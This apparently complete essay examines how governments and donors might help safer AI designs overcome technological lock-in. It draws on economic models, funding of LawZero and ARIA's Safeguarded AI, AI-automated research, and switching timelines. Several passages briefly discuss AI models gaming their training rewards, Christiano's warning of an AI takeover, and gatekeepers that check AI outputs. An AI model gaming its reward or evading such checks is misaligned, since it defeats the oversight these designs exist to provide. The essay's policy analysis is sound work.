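Converters let users of different technologies work together, which can remove the need to coordinate a move. With a perfect converter, the first mover would keep the benefit of all 100 users and get 18 a year instead of 15, so moving alone would be worthwhile. If the converter lost even 5% of the benefit from the other 99 users, the first mover would stay with the old technology. In the 1890s, rotary converters let electricity companies supply their direct-current customers from alternating-current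 power stations, so they could expand the new system without scrapping the old one. A converter can also prolong the old technology, as address sharing did for IPv4. In AI, the request format that most suppliers accept is already a useful converter, because it would let customers try a safer model without rewriting much software.

New technologies can also start in a protected niche, where users value one strength enough to tolerate high costs or other weaknesses. In 1958, solar cells were far too expensive for ordinary electricity supply, but they powered the American satellite Vanguard 1 because satellites needed a light, long-lasting source of power. Light-water reactors had a similar niche in submarines. AI with proven limits on its behaviour might start in power grids or water systems, whose operators may accept a less versatile system in return for a guarantee.

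Most changes in AI benefit a developer who adopts them alone, so waiting for others is rarely the main obstacle. It would be a bigger obstacle for a safer design that lost its developer customers, because much of the benefit would go to other people. A common deadline for switching wouldn't be enough, since each developer would still gain by going back to the riskier design. A regulator would have to keep enforcing the rule, whereas Swedish drivers had no wish to return to the left after their country switched to driving on the right.

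### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments can influence a contest between technologies most easily near its start, as Arthur's model showed, but that is also when they know least about which technology is best. David described this dilemma in *Narrow Windows, Blind Giants and Angry Orphans* (1986). The "blind giants" are public agencies with great power and little information. If they wait until they know more, the window for easy intervention closes, and forcing a change then strands people who have invested in the losing technology, the "orphans" of the title.

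David advised keeping the choice between technologies open for longer. A government that can't identify the best technology can still support the ones that are behind, so that none becomes too entrenched before people know more. This sacrifices some efficiency in the short term. In AI, it would mean paying for trials of several designs without committing to any. Developers can also change how they train a model whenever they start a new one, although opportunities to change chips come less often.

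### When temporary support is enough

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues modelled how long a government would have to support a cleaner technology. Firms in the model use a clean and a dirty input, and scientists choose which one to improve. Each improvement builds on earlier ones, and the more advanced input usually has the larger market, so scientists keep improving the dirty input if it starts ahead. Research subsidies and a tax on pollution can move them to the clean input. Once the clean input has caught up, scientists keep improving it because doing so is profitable, and the subsidies can end.

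The result depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 3, a 1% fall in the relative price of the clean input raises its use relative to the dirty one by about 3%. Using the article's figure of one third for the share of machines in production, temporary support can prevent an environmental disaster if the elasticity is above 1.5 and the damage has not already gone too far. Between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy can redirect research, but growth continues to increase the use of the dirty input, so the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning firms need both, and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

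When clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, clean research can need a very large subsidy at first. If clean and dirty research are equally likely to succeed, the return to clean research relative to dirty research is roughly (C/D) raised to the power of 2(ε − 1)/3, where C and D measure how advanced the clean and dirty inputs are and ε is the elasticity of substitution between them. When the clean input is half as advanced, clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research at an elasticity of 3, but less than 2% as much at an elasticity of 10. Buyers who can easily switch have little reason to buy the weaker product, though they will readily move to it once it improves.

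The longer the government delays its support, the longer that support has to last. If scientists can improve whichever input they work on by 10% a year, a clean input that starts half as advanced as the dirty one needs a little over seven years to catch up. If the government waits five years while scientists improve the dirty input, the clean one will then need a little over twelve years.

Nobody has estimated the elasticity of substitution between safer AI designs and today's systems, but some of these designs could clearly replace current products better than others.

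| Design | Could it replace today's systems? | Support it would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Model raising | Yes, if the trained model is equally capable | Temporary funding for trials |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | No, it works alongside an agent | Funding for development, and perhaps a rule requiring guardrails |
| Scientist AI as a general system | Only where people want predictions or advice | Lasting support or limits on agents |
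| Guaranteed safe AI | In machines with simple surroundings | Temporary support there, lasting support elsewhere |
| Sparse networks | Not at 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Basic research to reduce the cost |

Temporary support works when the safer technology is a close substitute for the dominant one, and only model raising clearly fits that description. A guardrail is more like a filter on a chimney, since it reduces the harm from the dominant technology without replacing it. Demand for guardrails may grow as companies use more agents, so a guardrail could become profitable without long-term subsidies.

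The analogy with clean energy is imperfect. People know that a solar panel emits no carbon while it runs, but nobody has shown that these AI designs would be safer at full scale. In the clean-energy model, progress on one input does nothing for the other. A safer AI design, however, could reuse chips, software and often a pretrained model, so it wouldn't have to repeat all the work that made today's systems capable.

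### What governments and donors have funded

LawZero has raised the most public money for a rival design. It started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). A Gates Foundation grant that August brought the total above $35 million (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025). Canada then signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*).

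On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had jointly committed up to C$300 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing capacity in Canada, according to Riehl's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The results so far are mainly theoretical. LawZero announced a mathematical safety case in July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), but the first demonstrations of working products are still planned for 2027.

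Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has already changed the direction of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which it launched in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes its original aim in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

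ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine-learning part, but cancelled the competition for this funding in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default". ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries, published eleven months later, support Dalrymple's forecast.

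The agency also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as energy networks. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the programme's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The £18 million went into tools for writing and checking proofs, and the applications work moved to cybersecurity.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for teams that build verified security software and £2–3 million for a team that attacks it. That call closed in July 2026, and the current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites builders to apply on a rolling basis. The programme will end in late 2027. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

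Safeguarded AI therefore no longer tries to change how all powerful AI reaches its users. It now builds tools for today's models to use, and ARIA hopes that AI companies will also train on them. Training on them could reduce reward gaming, because a proof is harder to game than a set of tests. The change was sensible for ARIA, but a funder that drops an alternative whenever commercial models improve quickly will have few left.

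Much other funding supports either safer versions of current systems or new designs that aren't mainly about safety. A British-Canadian project announced in July 2025 offers alignment researchers computing time and grants of up to $1.8 million, according to the Government of Canada (2025). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that AMI raised $1.03 billion in its first round, several times the total Canadian and German commitment to LawZero.

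### The risk of backing a worse design

Public bodies have made expensive mistakes in AI before. In 1982, Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, which spent more than $400 million over about a decade on parallel computers for symbolic AI. The machines found few commercial users, and neural networks later overtook symbolic AI. A safety programme could likewise back a design that turns out to be less safe, as promoters of sodium-cooled reactors may have done.

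Mabrok recommends that funding agencies reserve a fixed share of their budgets for research that challenges a field's basic assumptions, and that journals review such work by separate criteria. This would protect neglected ideas, but it wouldn't help a funder choose between them. To do that, a funder could pay for matched trials, giving each design enough money for a test at a useful scale, having outsiders run the test, and stopping the work if the design does badly. ARIA's readiness to cancel its own plans is encouraging, particularly compared with the Atomic Energy Commission's long commitment to the breeder reactor.

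### Automated research

Current AI could make rival approaches much cheaper to develop. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this.

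Research agents could revive ideas that people dropped because they lacked the time or software to develop them. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day. Agents could also write the code that a new architecture needs, including versions for different chips. They would do much less to reduce the cost of a large training run, because most of the money pays for computation.

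However, the companies that lead in today's technology also own the best research agents, and faster progress on that technology makes leaving it less attractive. If its basic value to the 100 users rose from 5 to 6, the gain from moving together would fall from 3 a year to 2. Over five years, a gain of 2 a year is worth 7.6, which is less than the switching cost of 10, so the group would no longer want to move.

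Mabrok calls AI a potential "lock-in amplifier" because most of its current uses in science speed up work within existing theories. Mabrok also gives reasons to hope that AI could help researchers move beyond those theories. A model's training text includes abandoned ideas and records of what current theories fail to explain, and a model has no career or research grant to protect. These reasons seem weaker for AI research than for science in general, because the training text also contains researchers' reasons for dismissing the old ideas, and developers train models to do well on today's tests.

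METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, which suggests that automation will initially favour the dominant approach. An agent can easily check whether a change lowers a transformer's prediction error, but it has no comparable way to measure whether an unfamiliar design would be safer. Mabrok proposes building AI systems specifically to explore alternatives, for example by matching forgotten methods with current problems. Developers could show whether such exploration is happening by publishing how much of their automated research goes to designs outside the mainstream.

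### Whether a switch would come in time

Even weak lock-in, which only delays the switch to a safer design, can do serious harm if danger arrives before the switch is complete. Suppose, for illustration, that the current design has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the safer one has none. The total risk is about 10% if the switch takes two years and 23% if it takes five.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The main worry is reward gaming.

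Past changes in training took between one and five years to go from a first convincing result to a widely used product. At that pace, a safer method that produced such a result at the end of 2027 would come into wide use between late 2028 and late 2032. Christiano's three years end in November 2029, so the switch would be in time only if it happened within about two years.

Developers can gain some time by slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait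 of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve later ones (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*). Such waits allow time for better security and testing, but the fastest past change in training took four times as long as even a 90-day wait.

Others expect society to have more time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička considers unhindered progress unlikely, because people react to what they expect from AI. Protest, political conflict and new rules could redirect or reverse AI's development before the most powerful systems arrive.

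Slow adoption would help if the main danger came from companies using AI throughout the economy. It would help less against Christiano's scenario, since a model that had learned to game its training could become dangerous inside the company that built it. Jedlička's argument applies to both dangers, but it gives no reason to expect opposition to succeed within three years.

If Christiano is right about the timing, the most useful designs are those that developers can add to their next models, such as guardrails and rewritten training text. Designs that need new chips or a decade of basic research can help only if the danger comes later or governments slow development down.
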